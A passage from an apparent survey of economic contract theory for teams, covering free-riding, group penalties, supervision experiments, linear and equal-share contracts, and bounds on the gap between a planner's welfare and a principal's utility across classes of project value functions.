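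Rasmusen proves that lotteries of this kind can support efficient effort if the partners are risk-averse enough or have enough wealth to lose beyond their shares. He also proves that if any budget-balancing contract can support efficient effort, a massacre contract can too, because it is the riskiest lottery available. The partners do not face the lottery if they all work.

These contracts give a principal no reason to sabotage the project, but they share some other problems of group penalties. The team may settle on a different equilibrium, and after a shortfall everyone would prefer to cancel the lottery before learning who has lost. Rasmusen suggests holding it after the partners have chosen their effort but before they know the output, when only someone who shirked has a reason to object. His model also assumes that output depends on effort alone. If bad luck could lower output, the team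 would sometimes hold its lottery even though everyone had worked.

Legros and Matthews (1993), in *Efficient and nearly efficient partnerships*, found that partners who are indifferent to risk can sometimes reach full efficiency too. They can do so when output depends on whichever partner contributes least, much like the all-or-nothing project above, and in almost any partnership where each partner has a limited number of actions to choose from. If Ada's careful work added exactly 50 to a project and Ben's added exactly 25, an output of 50 would mean that Ben had shirked, and an output of 25 would mean that Ada had. They could then agree that whoever shirked would pay a fine to the other. This would not work for ten agents who each add exactly 10, since an output of 90 could result from any one of them shirking.

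When partners can vary their effort smoothly, Legros and Matthews show that many teams can still get close to efficiency if one partner occasionally shirks on purpose. Suppose one of ten partners does nothing 1 percent of the time and otherwise exerts an effort of 1, without telling the others when he will shirk. If everyone else works efficiently, output is at least 9, so a lower output means that someone else has slacked. Each of the other nine must then pay a fine of 50 to the partner who sometimes shirks. A partner who slacks saves at most 0.5 and runs a 1 percent risk of losing 50, so he does not gain by slacking. The agreement must also pay the occasional shirker just enough for his extra effort that he is indifferent between working and shirking.

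Average welfare is then 4.995, and nobody ever pays a fine. But the partners have to be able to pay a fine of about fifty times their normal earnings, and getting closer to 5 would take even larger fines. Legros and Matthews find that the only limit on how close such teams can get is how much liability the partners can bear, which is zero in a model with limited liability.

### Watching who works

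An early remedy for free-riding is supervision. In *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization*, Alchian and Demsetz (1972) explained the firm as a team with a monitor who measures what each member does. The monitor might shirk too, so they make her the residual claimant, who keeps whatever is left after paying everyone else and therefore gains from any shirking she prevents.

Essential Scholars' *Essential UCLA School of Economics* (2023) compares this with a professor who had students write research papers in groups and appointed leaders to oversee them. The leaders could not dismiss anyone and had little reason to start a conflict with students they would keep meeting in other classes. Some shirking continued, although other arrangements would probably have been more trouble than they were worth.

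A principal who can see effort has to pay each agent only his cost. For the ten agents who each add 10 at a cost of 9, she would pay 90 and keep 10, so supervising them all raises welfare as long as it costs less than 9. More generally, the value of supervision depends on how the agents' efforts combine. Babaioff and colleagues study the ratio of a principal's profit when she can see effort to her profit when she cannot. If each agent adds less when others work, this ratio grows at most linearly with the number of agents. If each adds more when others work, the ratio has no upper bound, so she can lose nearly all of her profit when effort is hidden.

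This result differs from the one for the all-or-nothing project, where hidden effort caused no loss, because Babaioff and colleagues assume that a project has some chance of success even if nobody works. Their agents can therefore always shirk and hope the project succeeds anyway.

People who work together for a long time may not need a supervisor. *Information Sharing and Moral Hazard in Teams* (2017), a study of professional cycling teams, describes how a team can reach efficient effort through bonuses that members keep paying because the relationship is worth more to them than the money they would save by stopping. The paper adds that this solution deals only with hidden effort, while a cycling team must also find out which riders are in good form that day. Models of combinatorial contracts also leave out this remedy, because their projects happen only once.

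### Do people free-ride?

Nalbantian and Schotter (1997), in *Productivity Under Group Incentives*, tested several of these schemes in a laboratory with 408 New York University students. In most of the experiments, students worked in anonymous groups of six. In each round, every student chose an effort level from 0 to 100, which cost them its square divided by 100. The computer added up the group's effort levels, added a random amount between −40 and 40, and multiplied the result by 1.5 to get the group's revenue. Students saw their group's output but not one another's choices. They played 25 rounds under one payment scheme and 25 under another, and earned about $14 to $15 on average.

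When a group shares its revenue equally, a student who raises their number by 1 receives only a sixth of the extra 1.5, or 0.25. The student's best choice is then 12.5, whatever the others do. This is a sixth of the efficient choice of 75, as the theory predicts for six partners. Groups that started with equal sharing chose an average of 34.86 in the first round, almost half the efficient level, but the average had fallen to 18.63 by the 25th round. The students free-rode somewhat less than the theory predicts, but moved towards its prediction as they gained experience. Groups that had previously played under a different scheme also shirked under equal sharing, however well they had done before.

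Nalbantian and Schotter also tried a group target. If revenue reached the level that efficient effort would produce on average, the students shared it, and otherwise each received almost nothing. Efficient effort is an equilibrium under this scheme, but because revenue is partly random, a group in which everyone chose 75 would still miss the target about half the time. Each student could then expect only about 3.5 points a round, while equal sharing would give them about 17 even if everybody shirked. Groups that missed the target often enough usually gave up, and their output collapsed. Even with a lower target or no randomness, this scheme did much worse than the best one. These results suggest that bad equilibria and the risk of relying on others are serious practical objections to group penalties.

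The best group scheme made two teams compete, and the team with the lower output paid part of its revenue to the other. It produced higher average effort in the final rounds than any of the group targets. It also balances the budget across the two teams, so nobody has to collect forfeited money, but it needs a second team doing the same job.

Supervision worked only when checks were frequent. Students received a high wage unless the experimenters caught them choosing an effort below 75, in which case they received a low one. When the chance of a check was 70 percent, the typical student chose the efficient effort. At 30 percent, shirking paid better, and effort fell to nearly zero among students who had already experienced the 70 percent chance. Only 30 students took part in these two experiments, so the exact figures are less reliable than those for equal sharing.

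Choosing a number on a screen is very different from doing a job. Nalbantian and Schotter acknowledge that real colleagues can talk to one another, establish norms and notice who is slacking, and earlier experiments had found that communication greatly increases cooperation. But free-riding also appears in physical work. In an experiment published in 1993, Erev and colleagues had people pick oranges in an orchard. Effort declined rapidly under team pay and ended up well below effort under individual pay. Competition between teams seemed to remove the difference.

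The effects of competition between teams depend on its form. A later field experiment in a firm, *Team Incentives*, found that publishing a ranking of the teams reduced average productivity by 14 percent, while a tournament with cash prizes raised it by 24 percent. Both led workers to choose teammates of similar ability instead of friends. The rankings harmed only the least productive teams, and the prizes helped only the most productive ones. The study's explanation is that friendships make a team more productive, and that stronger incentives can crowd out this effect.

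The welfare lost to free-riding should also grow with the size of the team. *Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts* (Rasmusen and Zenger, 1990) shows that small teams can write more efficient contracts than large ones when the principal sees only a team's joint output, and finds that US survey data fit this pattern.

Most studies of real firms that Nalbantian and Schotter reviewed found that group pay raises productivity, although many of them did not control well for other explanations. This is compatible with free-riding, because a worker on a fixed wage keeps none of what he adds, while an equal partner in a team of ten keeps a tenth. In theory, shared pay therefore produces more effort than a fixed wage, but much less than would maximise welfare.

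## How linear contracts divide a project's value

Shared pay gives agents less reason to work than a planner would like, yet those who do work usually receive more than their effort costs them. The excess is the agent's rent, and the minimum-share formula determines its size. An agent i in team S receives share × f(S) on average, so

rent = share × f(S) − cost.

At the minimum share, the cost equals the share times the agent's marginal contribution, which is f(S) − f(S without i). Substituting this for the cost gives

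rent = share × f(S) − share × (f(S) − f(S without i)) = share × f(S without i).

An agent's rent equals what the agent could have collected by shirking while the others worked, because the minimum share leaves the agent indifferent between working and shirking. In the hospital's project, Ada holds a 10 percent share and Ben alone would produce 25, so her rent is 2.5. Ben holds a 20 percent share and Ada alone would produce 50, so his rent is 10.

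Welfare is the principal's utility plus the agents' utilities, and under minimum shares a working agent's utility is his rent. Agents outside the team get nothing. So

principal's utility = welfare − sum of the agents' rents.

For the hospital, this is 65 − 12.5 = 52.5. Rents are an expense to the principal, so she looks for the team with the highest welfare minus rents, whereas a planner ignores rents.

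The principal's choice can differ from the planner's even when both hire the same number of people. Suppose Dana adds 30 to a project at a cost of 3, Eli adds 60 at a cost of 48, and Fay adds 10 at a cost of 2, regardless of who else works. Their minimum shares are 10, 80 and 20 percent, which total 110 percent, so the project cannot pay for all three.

| Team | Total share | Welfare | Rents | Principal's utility |
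|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 10% | 27 | 0 | 27 |
| Dana and Fay | 30% | 35 | 7 | 28 |
| Dana and Eli | 90% | 39 | 30 | 9 |
| Eli and Fay | 100% | 20 | 20 | 0 |

The planner pairs Dana with Eli, who adds 12 to welfare, rather than Fay, who would add only 8. The principal chooses Fay because Eli's effort costs most of what it produces, so he needs an 80 percent share of the project's value, including the 30 that Dana produces without him.

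The planner only needs each agent's share to be at least the minimum. If the hospital gave Ada and Ben half of the value each, both would still work and welfare would still be 65. The planner can divide the value left over after the minimum shares among the agents and the principal as she likes.

### Ten agents who each add 10

Aharoni and colleagues use a project with ten agents to distinguish welfare from the principal's utility. Each agent who works adds 10 to the project's value at a cost of 1, regardless of who else works, so each needs a 10 percent share to be willing to work. If k of them work, the project is worth 10k, the effort costs k, and welfare is 9k. The agents' shares add up to k/10, so the principal pays out k/10 × 10k = k² and keeps 10k − k².

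| Agents working | Project value | Total pay | Rent per agent | Welfare | Principal's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 20 | 4 | 1 | 18 | 16 |
| 3 | 30 | 9 | 2 | 27 | 21 |
| 4 | 40 | 16 | 3 | 36 | 24 |
| 5 | 50 | 25 | 4 | 45 | 25 |
| 6 | 60 | 36 | 5 | 54 | 24 |
| 7 | 70 | 49 | 6 | 63 | 21 |
| 8 | 80 | 64 | 7 | 72 | 16 |
| 9 | 90 | 81 | 8 | 81 | 9 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 9 | 90 | 0 |

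The planner hires all ten agents, which gives a welfare of 90 and leaves the principal with nothing. When the principal chooses, she hires five agents and keeps 25, and welfare is 45.

The principal stops at five agents because a sixth would add 10 to the project's value but 11 to the total she pays. The sixth agent would receive 10 percent of a project worth 60, which is 6. The other five also hold 10 percent each, so each would get 1 more for the same work when the project's value rises by 10. The sixth agent's effort costs only 1, so hiring that agent would raise welfare by 9 but lower the principal's utility by 1.

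With identical agents whose contributions add up, the principal always wants to promise the agents half of the project's value. That value is proportional to the total share she promises, so she maximises (1 − total share) × total share, which peaks at one half. The planner keeps hiring until the shares reach 100 percent or she runs out of agents. If the pool had held only five agents, the principal and the planner would both have hired all of them.

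The problem that free-riding causes depends on the cost of effort. When each of the ten agents has a cost of 9, free-riding destroys nine tenths of the possible welfare, but the planner and the principal agree on whom to hire. When each has a cost of 1, free-riding destroys no welfare if a planner chooses the team, so the whole loss comes from the principal's reluctance to pay rents.

### How shares change as a team grows

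In that project, an agent's share stays at 10 percent however many colleagues join. If the agents are substitutes, meaning that each adds less when more of the others work, a new colleague raises everyone's minimum share. Suppose careful work costs 5 for each of the two annotators who label many of the same scans. One annotator working alone adds 50 and needs a 10 percent share. When both work, each adds 25 and needs 20 percent. The project value, the cost and the welfare are the same as for Ada and Ben, but the hospital keeps 60 percent of 75, or 45, instead of 52.5. It would also keep 45 with one annotator, so adding the second raises welfare by 20 but doesn't benefit the hospital. The annotators receive the whole gain, because each earns a rent of 10 when both work, while one working alone earns no rent.

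With complements, by contrast, an agent adds more value when he has more colleagues, so his minimum share falls as the team grows. Each of the three projects below has ten agents, whose effort costs 1 apiece, and is worth 100 if all ten work.

| | Substitutes | Contributions add up | Complements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value if k agents work | 20k − k² | 10k | k² |
| Tenth agent adds | 1 | 10 | 19 |
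| Planner's choice | 7 agents, welfare 84 | 10 agents, welfare 90 | 10 agents, welfare 90 |
| Principal's choice | 4 agents, welfare 60 | 5 agents, welfare 45 | 10 agents, welfare 90 |
| Principal keeps | 44.3 | 25 | 47.4 |

With substitutes, seven agents each add 7 and must each receive a seventh of the project's value, which leaves nothing for the principal. If an eighth joined, each would add only 5 and need a fifth, for a total of 160 percent. With complements, a single agent needs 100 percent, two agents need a third each, and ten need about 5 percent each. Because each new agent lowers the total share, the principal wants the same ten agents as the planner, though she still pays 42.6 in rents. Rents vanish only if removing any single agent makes the project worthless. This is true of the all-or-nothing project from the previous section, where f(S without i) is zero for every agent,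 so the principal keeps all of the welfare.

How the project's value grows as agents join also affects which teams are feasible. Aharoni and colleagues note that with substitutes, any part of a feasible team is itself feasible, because dropping a member never raises the shares that the others need. With complements, a team can be feasible even if none of its parts are. In one of their examples, there are ten agents and work costs each of them 2. The full team needs 95.7 percent of the value, while a team of nine would need 100.6 percent and every smaller team would also need more than 100 percent.

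Many projects are neither of these. Suppose a firm will publish the better of two works, a report worth 10 that one writer can finish alone or a film to which two film-makers contribute 6 each. If the writer works, one film-maker adds nothing, because half a film is worth only 6. If the other film-maker also works, the film is worth 12 and each of them adds 2. A film-maker's share is therefore lower in the larger team, even though no team produces more than its members would produce separately. This is an example of the XOS projects mentioned earlier, whose value is that of the best of several plans, with each person contributing a fixed amount to each plan. XOS projects include every project with substitutes, and they are harder to analyse because shares can move either way.

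When agents are identical and the project's value function f is XOS, however, Aharoni and colleagues show that no agent's marginal contribution in a team of k exceeds a k-th of the project's value. Each agent's pay is his cost times f(S) ÷ his marginal contribution, so he gets at least k times his cost. The principal's wage bill therefore grows at least with the square of the team's size, while the total cost of effort grows in proportion to it. This bound does not apply to complements. In the table above, ten complementary agents get 5.3 times their cost, which is less than the tenfold minimum under XOS.

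### Why shares, when the principal knows little

All of these calculations assume that a contract is a set of shares, which may not be the best contract for a project with more than two possible outcomes. But shares are the safest choice for a principal who knows only what each team would produce on average. Carroll proved in 2015 that a linear contract also gives a principal the highest utility in the worst case when she knows only some of the actions available to a single agent, as Dütting and colleagues recount. *Robust Incentives for Teams* (Dai and Toikka, 2022) extended this result to several agents, both for a team that wants to guarantee its welfare and for a principal who wants to guarantee her own utility.

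In Dai and Toikka's model, the agents know everything they could do, while the principal knows only some of it. A contract may depend on any detail of the outcome, including measures of individual performance. The working-paper version (2017) uses a tournament to show how rewarding individual performance can backfire. Suppose two salespeople compete for a bonus of 10, which they split if they tie. Each turns out to have a way to win that takes no effort, such as claiming credit for the other's sales, but if both do it, nothing gets sold. If neither does it, their expected winnings add up to 10, so at least one of them expects 5 or less and could get 10 for certain by claiming the credit. The other then gets nothing unless they do the same. In the only equilibrium, both claim credit and the principal pays 10 for no sales, which is worse for her than offering no bonus.

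Dai and Toikka prove that a contract that fails to align the agents' interests guarantees the principal no more than paying nothing would. Interests are aligned when all the agents' payments rise and fall together along a straight line. If the agents divide the whole output among themselves, aligned payments must be fixed shares of it, because they move in proportion to one another and add up to the output. When the principal keeps part of the output, linear shares again give the best guarantee, since they stop the agents from gaining at her expense as well as at one another's.

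The guarantee itself shows free-riding at work. Suppose Ada and Ben split the whole 75 equally. Ada might discover a shortcut that saves her the 5 of effort and lowers the project's value by 10. Since she bears only half of the loss, she is willing to take it. If Ben finds one too, the value falls by 20 and nobody bears any cost, so welfare is 55 instead of 65. In general, a team that divides the whole value can guarantee a welfare of

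f(S) − sum of (cost ÷ share),

whenever this is positive. The shares that maximise it are proportional to the square roots of the agents' costs, and the guarantee is then f(S) minus the square of the sum of those roots. A single agent only has to produce more than his cost, but a team must clear this higher bar before any guarantee is possible.

When k of the ten agents are hired, each adding 10 at a cost of 1, the formula gives 10k − k², which is also the principal's utility under minimum shares. A planner who insisted on a guarantee would therefore hire five agents and give each a fifth of the project, which guarantees a welfare of 25, whereas hiring all ten would guarantee nothing. Under Dai and Toikka's formula for the principal's best contract, a principal who insisted on a guarantee would hire only three agents, give them about 55 percent in total, and be guaranteed a utility of 6.1.

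These results assume that everyone is indifferent to risk, that agents never have to pay, and that the agents play the equilibrium that is best for the principal's objective. They also assume that the principal prepares for every conceivable extra action. Dai and Toikka call this a strong assumption and acknowledge that its prediction, that all teams use linear contracts, is plainly false. They present robustness as one of several forces that push contracts towards aligned pay. They also don't consider a principal who asks the agents what they can do, although the agents know and would all answer truthfully in one equilibrium.

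Later papers vary the model. In *Robust performance evaluation of independent agents*, Kambhampati (2024) finds that a principal who wants the best guarantee should link agents' pay even when their work is independent. Dai and Toikka's result covers contracts that the principal fixes in advance. *Optimal Robust Contract Design* (2024) extends the analysis to a principal who picks a linear contract at random.

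### Equal shares

Minimum shares can differ greatly within a team, and many employers cannot or will not pay people so unequally. Public pay scales often set a single salary for each rank. Ding, Li and Sun (2026), in *Multi-Agent Non-Discriminatory Contracts*, mention the British wholesaler Suma Wholefoods, a worker cooperative with equal pay, and the Spanish Mondragon cooperatives, whose agreed ratios of top to bottom pay range from 3 to 9.

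If everyone on a team must get the same share, that share has to be the highest of the members' minimum shares. Ada and Ben would each get 20 percent, and the hospital would keep 45 instead of 52.5. It also keeps 45 by hiring Ada alone, so it would gain nothing by adding Ben.

In *Equal-Pay Contracts*, Feldman, Gal-Tzur and colleagues (2026) measure the loss from equal shares by the price of equality, the principal's best utility with unrestricted shares divided by her best utility with equal ones. Ding and colleagues, working independently, give a short argument that bounds this ratio when agents are substitutes. They list the agents in the principal's best unrestricted team from the highest share to the lowest, and cut the list into groups of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Everyone in the group of 8 can be hired for the share of its first member. Eight such shares add up to no more than the first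 eight shares on the list, since each of those is at least as large. The principal can therefore hire any one group at equal pay without promising away more of the project than before. The groups' values add up to at least the value of the whole team, and a team of a thousand makes only ten groups, so the best group earns her at least a tenth of her original utility.

Feldman and colleagues sharpen this bound. With n agents, the price of equality grows in the worst case like log n ÷ log log n for every class of projects from additive (where the agents' contributions sum) to XOS. For subadditive projects, where a team never produces more than its parts would separately, the worst case grows faster, at least in proportion to √n.

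The worst case for equal pay is a project in which contributions simply add up. Agent 1 adds 1, agent 2 adds a half, agent 3 a third, and so on, and the minimum share each agent needs in order to work shrinks at the same rate. With a thousand agents, agent 1 needs 6.7 percent of the project's value, agent 2 needs half of that, and all thousand together need 50 percent. The project is worth about 7.5 and the principal keeps 3.7. Under equal pay, anyone who works beside agent 1 must also get 6.7 percent, so the principal can afford at most 14 people. She does best by hiring the first four, which leaves her with 1.5. She could lower the common share by leaving out agent 1, but she would lose the most productive person. The loss from equal pay grows slowly with the number of agents. With a million, she would keep 7.2 with unrestricted shares and 2.0 with equal ones.

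The planner is also worse off in this project, because equal pay makes the full team infeasible. Feldman and colleagues show that the same bound holds for welfare in a narrower class of substitutes, which includes all projects with additive contributions.

Some inequality recovers much of the loss. Ding and colleagues prove that if the highest share may be up to √n times the lowest, which is about 32 times for a thousand agents, the principal can always keep at least a third of her best utility. For two agents they find the exact price when one share may be at most β times the other:

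1 + 1/√(β + 1).

This is 1.71 for equal pay and 1.32 at Mondragon's widest ratio of 9.

### Shares that nobody envies

The swap test from Chen and colleagues is more lenient than equal pay because it requires only a common floor under the shares. When agents are substitutes, that floor depends on rents. If Ada and Ben swap shares, Ben shirks and Ada collects 20 percent of the 50 that she produces alone. That amount, 10, is also Ben's rent under the original contract. Ada bears the same cost of effort before and after the swap, so she does not envy Ben if her original pay was at least 10. In general, the cheapest contract that passes the test pays every team member at least the largest rent that any member would earn under minimum shares. Here that is 10 out of 75, so Ada's share must be at least 13.3 percent.

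A floor of this kind costs the hospital little, but it is expensive in a large team because one agent's rent sets everyone else's pay. In the project with a thousand agents, which is worth 7.5, agent 1's rent would be 0.43 if they all worked. Paying each of them that much would cost 433.

Chen and colleagues prove that the best contract that passes the test earns the principal at most about 1.445 times as much as the best equal-pay contract, and that some projects reach this factor. Equal pay always passes the test, so the principal never loses more than she would under equal pay. But her worst-case loss compared with unrestricted shares still grows like log n ÷ log log n, as it does under equal pay. The test leaves little room for unequal shares because a team rarely loses most of its value when one agent leaves. If the team would keep at least half of its value without Ben, Ada's share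 must be at least half of his. At most one agent in a team can be responsible for more than half of the value, so the shares of all the others must lie within a factor of two of one another.

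## How far apart the two objectives can be

A principal can never keep more than the welfare that a planner could create, but she may keep much less. When ten agents each add 10 at a cost of 1, the planner's best welfare is 90 and the principal's best utility is 25, a ratio of 3.6. The welfare–utility gap is the largest value that this ratio can take over a whole class of projects:

gap = largest (best feasible welfare ÷ best principal's utility).

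The two amounts can come from different teams, as they do here. A gap of 1 would mean the principal can always keep everything a planner could create. If the gap is large, some projects could create a lot of welfare but would earn the principal very little.

### Three ratios

Two other ratios resemble this one, but all three take different values on a project in which each of ten agents adds 10 at a cost of 2.5, regardless of who else works, and so needs a 25 percent share.

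| | Agents working | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained welfare | 10 | 75 |
| Best feasible welfare | 4 | 30 |
| Welfare when the principal picks the team | 2 | 15 |
| Principal's best utility | 2 | 10 |

Free-riding reduces the amount from 75 to 30, because at 25 percent each the project can pay only four agents. It then falls to 15 because the principal hires only two agents to maximize her own utility. The last difference, of 5, is the rent those two agents receive.

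The welfare–utility gap is about 30 ÷ 10 = 3, which excludes the loss from free-riding because a planner would suffer it too. Unconstrained welfare divided by the principal's utility is 75 ÷ 10 = 7.5, which includes all three reductions. This ratio can reach n with n agents who are not complements. Unconstrained welfare divided by the welfare of the team the principal picks is 75 ÷ 15 = 5. This ratio measures the welfare lost because effort is hidden and the principal pursues her own interest, regardless of who gets the money.

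The gap ratio can be larger or smaller than the ratio of lost welfare. If the cost of effort were 1 instead of 2.5, the gap ratio would be 3.6 and the ratio of lost welfare would be 2.

### The price of unaccountability

Babaioff and colleagues introduced the ratio of lost welfare in the 2006 conference version of their paper and called it the price of unaccountability. They take the worst ratio over all the values a successful project could have for the principal. If several teams give her the same utility, they use the one with the lowest welfare.

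In their smallest example, two agents are each responsible for one task. A task succeeds with probability 3/4 if its agent works and 1/4 if he shirks, and working costs him 1. If the project needs both tasks, it succeeds with probability 9/16 when both agents work, 3/16 when one does and 1/16 when neither does. If the principal could dictate effort, she would have both agents work once a success was worth more than 4 to her. With hidden effort, she has to promise each agent 8/3 for a success. Her expected total payment is then 3 for effort that costs the agents 2, so she hires nobody until a success is worth 6. At that value, welfare is 1.375 if both agents work and 0.375 if neither does, a ratio of 11/3, or about 3.7.

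If either task is enough for the project to succeed, the worst-case ratio is only 19/13, or about 1.5. The principal then hires one agent once a success is worth about 5.8 to her, while someone who could dictate effort would do so at 2.7. In both examples, the worst case falls at a value where the principal switches from one team to another. In general, it falls at a value where either she or someone who could dictate effort would switch, because between those values the teams stay the same and the ratio either only rises or only falls.

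For n agents whose tasks must all succeed, Babaioff and colleagues find an exact formula. If a task succeeds with probability γ when its agent shirks and 1 − γ when he works, then

price = (1/γ − 1)^(n − 1) + 1 − γ/(1 − γ).

With γ = 1/4, the price is about 82 for five agents and nearly 20,000 for ten. The principal hires either everyone or nobody in such a project. At the value where she is indifferent, hiring all ten agents would give them rents of 5 in total and leave her with 0.00025, the same as she would get if nobody worked and the project almost never succeeded. Nearly all the welfare gained by hiring them would go to the agents, so she has no reason to do it.

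If success at any one task is enough for the project to succeed, the price for two agents never exceeds 2. The 2006 paper left the case of larger teams open. In the 2012 journal version, Babaioff and colleagues renamed the ratio the social price of unobservability, to distinguish it from the principal's price, which is the ratio of unconstrained welfare to the principal's utility. When agents add less to a larger team, both prices are at most 2n, the linear limit mentioned earlier.

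They also constructed a project with n agents in which the principal's price is at least n/2. A simplified version is worth 10 if nobody works, and each of ten agents adds 10 to it at a cost of 5. To cover that cost, each agent the principal hires must receive half of the project's value. If she hires one, she keeps half of 20, the same 10 she would have with none. Hiring two would leave her nothing. If all ten worked, welfare would be 110 − 50 = 60, six times the most she can keep. The standard model excludes this case because it assumes that a project is worth nothing if nobody works.

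### Five kinds of project

The size of the gap depends on how the agents' contributions combine. Researchers group project values into classes that they also use to study auctions. *Multi-Agent Combinatorial Contracts* (Dütting, Ezra and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard definitions of the first four classes below. The examples show the value that one, two and three identical agents produce.

| Class | Rule | Example |
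|---|---|---|
| Additive | Each agent adds a fixed amount, whoever else works | 10, 20, 30 |
| Submodular | An agent never adds more when more colleagues work | 10, 12, 14 |
| XOS | The value is that of the best of several additive plans | 10, 12, 18 |
| Subadditive | Two groups never produce more together than the sum of what each produces alone | 10, 12, 22 |
| Supermodular | An agent never adds less when more colleagues work | 10, 25, 45 |

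In the submodular, XOS and subadditive examples, one agent produces 10, two produce 12, and three produce the most that the class allows. In the submodular project, the third agent can add no more than the second, who added 2, so the maximum is 14. In the XOS project, the agents have a joint plan to which each contributes 6, for a total of 18, and each also has a solo plan worth 10. Three agents cannot produce more than 18, because a plan with a higher total would credit some pair with more than 12, and a pair produces only 12. In the subadditive project, three agents can produce at most what a pair and a single agent produce separately, 12 + 10 = 22.

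Every additive project is also submodular, every submodular project is XOS, and every XOS project is subadditive. Supermodular projects, which are those with complements, lie outside this hierarchy unless they are additive. Additive projects satisfy every rule in the table.

Before Aharoni and colleagues studied the gap, the best known bound was 2n, and nobody knew whether the gap had to grow with the number of agents. Their results and the general bound of n for projects without complements are as follows.

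| Class | Largest gap shown | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Additive or submodular | 4 | 5 |
| XOS with identical agents | 4 | about 16 |
| XOS | 4 | 188 |
| Subadditive | grows like √n | n |
| Supermodular | unlimited | none |

### Why the gap is at most 5 with diminishing returns

The proof for submodular projects takes the planner's best team and breaks it into pieces that the principal would be willing to hire. It relies on the fact that an agent's minimum share never rises when colleagues leave a submodular project. A group that takes up at most half of the value as part of the full team therefore needs at most half of its own value when it works alone. The principal keeps the other half, so for such a group

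welfare ≤ project value ≤ 2 × principal's utility.

A single agent earns no rent, so a principal who hires just one agent keeps all the welfare he creates. The welfare of a team is at most the sum of the welfares of its parts, because splitting the team never lowers the total value and leaves the total cost unchanged.

Suppose first that nobody on the planner's team needs more than half of the value. Put its members into group A one at a time, for as long as their shares add up to at most half. The next agent, who would take the total above half, is B, and the remaining agents form group C. The shares of the whole team add up to at most 1, and A and B together need more than half, so C needs less than half. Then

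welfare of the team ≤ welfare of A + welfare of B + welfare of C
≤ 2 × utility from A + utility from B + 2 × utility from C
≤ 5 × best principal's utility.

If one agent needs more than half of the value, the others together need less than half. The same reasoning then gives 1 for that agent and 2 for the rest, which add up to a factor of 3.

In the project from the previous section, k agents produce 20k − k² at a cost of 1 each. The planner hires seven agents, who each need a seventh of the value. Three fit into A, the fourth is B, and the last three form C. If three agents work without the others, the total share they need falls from 43 to 20 percent, and the principal keeps 40.8 of the 51 they produce. With her own best team, she keeps 44.3. The planner's welfare of 84 is 1.9 times that amount, so the gap here is far below 5.

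The principal can therefore always keep at least a fifth of the welfare that a planner could create. The welfare of the team she picks is at least as large as her utility, so it is also at least a fifth of the planner's. Her choice can still lose half of the welfare, as in the project with ten agents who each add 10 at a cost of 1.

Larger versions of the same project show that the bound cannot fall below 4. If each of n agents adds n at a cost of 1, the planner hires all of them and creates a welfare of n² − n. The principal hires half of them, pays them half of what they produce, and keeps n²/4. The ratio is

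4 − 4/n,

which is 3.6 for ten agents and 3.96 for a hundred. She ends up with a quarter of the value that all the agents could produce, and the cost of effort, which keeps the ratio below 4, becomes negligible in a large team.

The proof probably has some slack. It treats A and C as if each needed half of the value and then counts B as well, although the three together need at most all of it. The true gap for submodular projects is between 4 and 5.

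### XOS projects

The splitting argument fails for XOS projects because a smaller team can need larger shares, as in the film-makers' case. In the XOS example from the table, if effort costs 1, three agents need 50 percent of the value in total, but two agents need 100 percent.

Aharoni and colleagues avoid this problem for identical agents by choosing the size of the smaller team carefully. Suppose the planner's best team has n members, each of whom adds m to its value f(n). In an XOS project with identical agents, m is at most f(n)/n, and a quarter of the team produces at least a quarter of the value.

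The principal begins with a quarter of the team and drops agents one at a time until each remaining agent adds more than m/2. Every agent she drops costs her at most m/2 of the value, and she drops fewer than n/4 of them, so she loses less than

(n/4) × (f(n)/2n) = f(n)/8.

The agents who remain therefore produce more than f(n)/4 − f(n)/8 = f(n)/8. Each needs less than twice the share he needed in the full team, but there are at most a quarter as many agents, so together they need at most half of the full team's total share, and hence at most 50 percent of the value. The principal keeps at least half of f(n)/8, or f(n)/16, and the planner's welfare is at most f(n). The gap is therefore at most 16, with a small correction when n is not a multiple of 4. The bound also holds if the agents contribute equally but have different costs.

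For XOS projects with agents of different kinds, Aharoni and colleagues get the bound of 188 by analysing an algorithm, described in the next section, that finds a team whose utility for the principal is at least 1/188 of the planner's welfare. They do not know whether the analysis is tight, and they expect later work to reduce the constant. The largest gap they show for any XOS project is the 4 from the additive example, so 188 is probably far too high. The result matters mainly because it bounds the gap by a constant, however many agents there are.

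### Where the constant bound fails

A subadditive project can have a valuable full team but no useful team of intermediate size. In an example by Aharoni and colleagues, a hundred agents together produce 100, and effort costs each of them 0.1. A single agent produces 10.8, and each further agent adds about 0.8 until ninety-nine agents produce 90. The hundredth agent then adds 10.

Each agent in the full team therefore has a marginal contribution of 10 and needs 1 percent of the value. These shares add up to exactly 100 percent, so the team is feasible and creates a welfare of 90 but leaves the principal with nothing. In a team of fifty, each agent adds only 0.8 and needs about 12 percent, so paying them all would take six times what the team produces. The principal does best by hiring one agent and keeping 10.7.

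The ratio is 90 ÷ 10.7, or about 8.4. The published lower bound is √n − 1, which would be 9 here, but its calculation uses 10 instead of 10.8 for the value of a single agent. The gap still grows like √n. With 10,000 agents, the same construction gives a ratio of about 98.

The example also doesn't require the shares to add up to exactly 100 percent. If effort cost 0.09, the full team would need 90 percent and the principal could keep 10 percent, but she would still prefer to hire one agent, and the ratio would be about 8.5.

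When agents' efforts are complements, the gap between welfare and the principal's utility has no limit. Suppose that a team of k agents produces a value of k² + k, and that effort costs each agent 2. The last agent to join adds 2k, so each agent needs a share of 2 ÷ 2k, or 1/k, of the value to be willing to work. These shares add up to 1 in a team of any size, so the principal always gets 0. Welfare is k² − k, which is 2 with two agents and 90 with ten.

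This is a simplified version of the published example, the project from the previous section in which only the full team of ten is feasible. The published calculation contains an arithmetic slip. Aharoni and colleagues subtract k/n from the value of every team except the full one, but then treat the last agent's contribution as 2n when it is 2n + 1 − 1/n. A contribution of 2n would leave the principal with nothing. With the correct value and ten agents, the principal keeps 4.7, so the ratio is 19. In general, the ratio is 2n − 1, which grows with the number of agents but is finite for any given number. Without the subtraction, the principal gets nothing however few agents there are.

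The principal's utility is exactly zero only because effort costs exactly 2, but a slightly lower cost gives almost the same result. If effort costs 1.99, motivating all ten agents takes 99.5 percent of the value, so the principal keeps 0.55 while welfare is 90.1. The ratio of welfare to the principal's utility is then about 164, and it grows without limit as the cost approaches 2.

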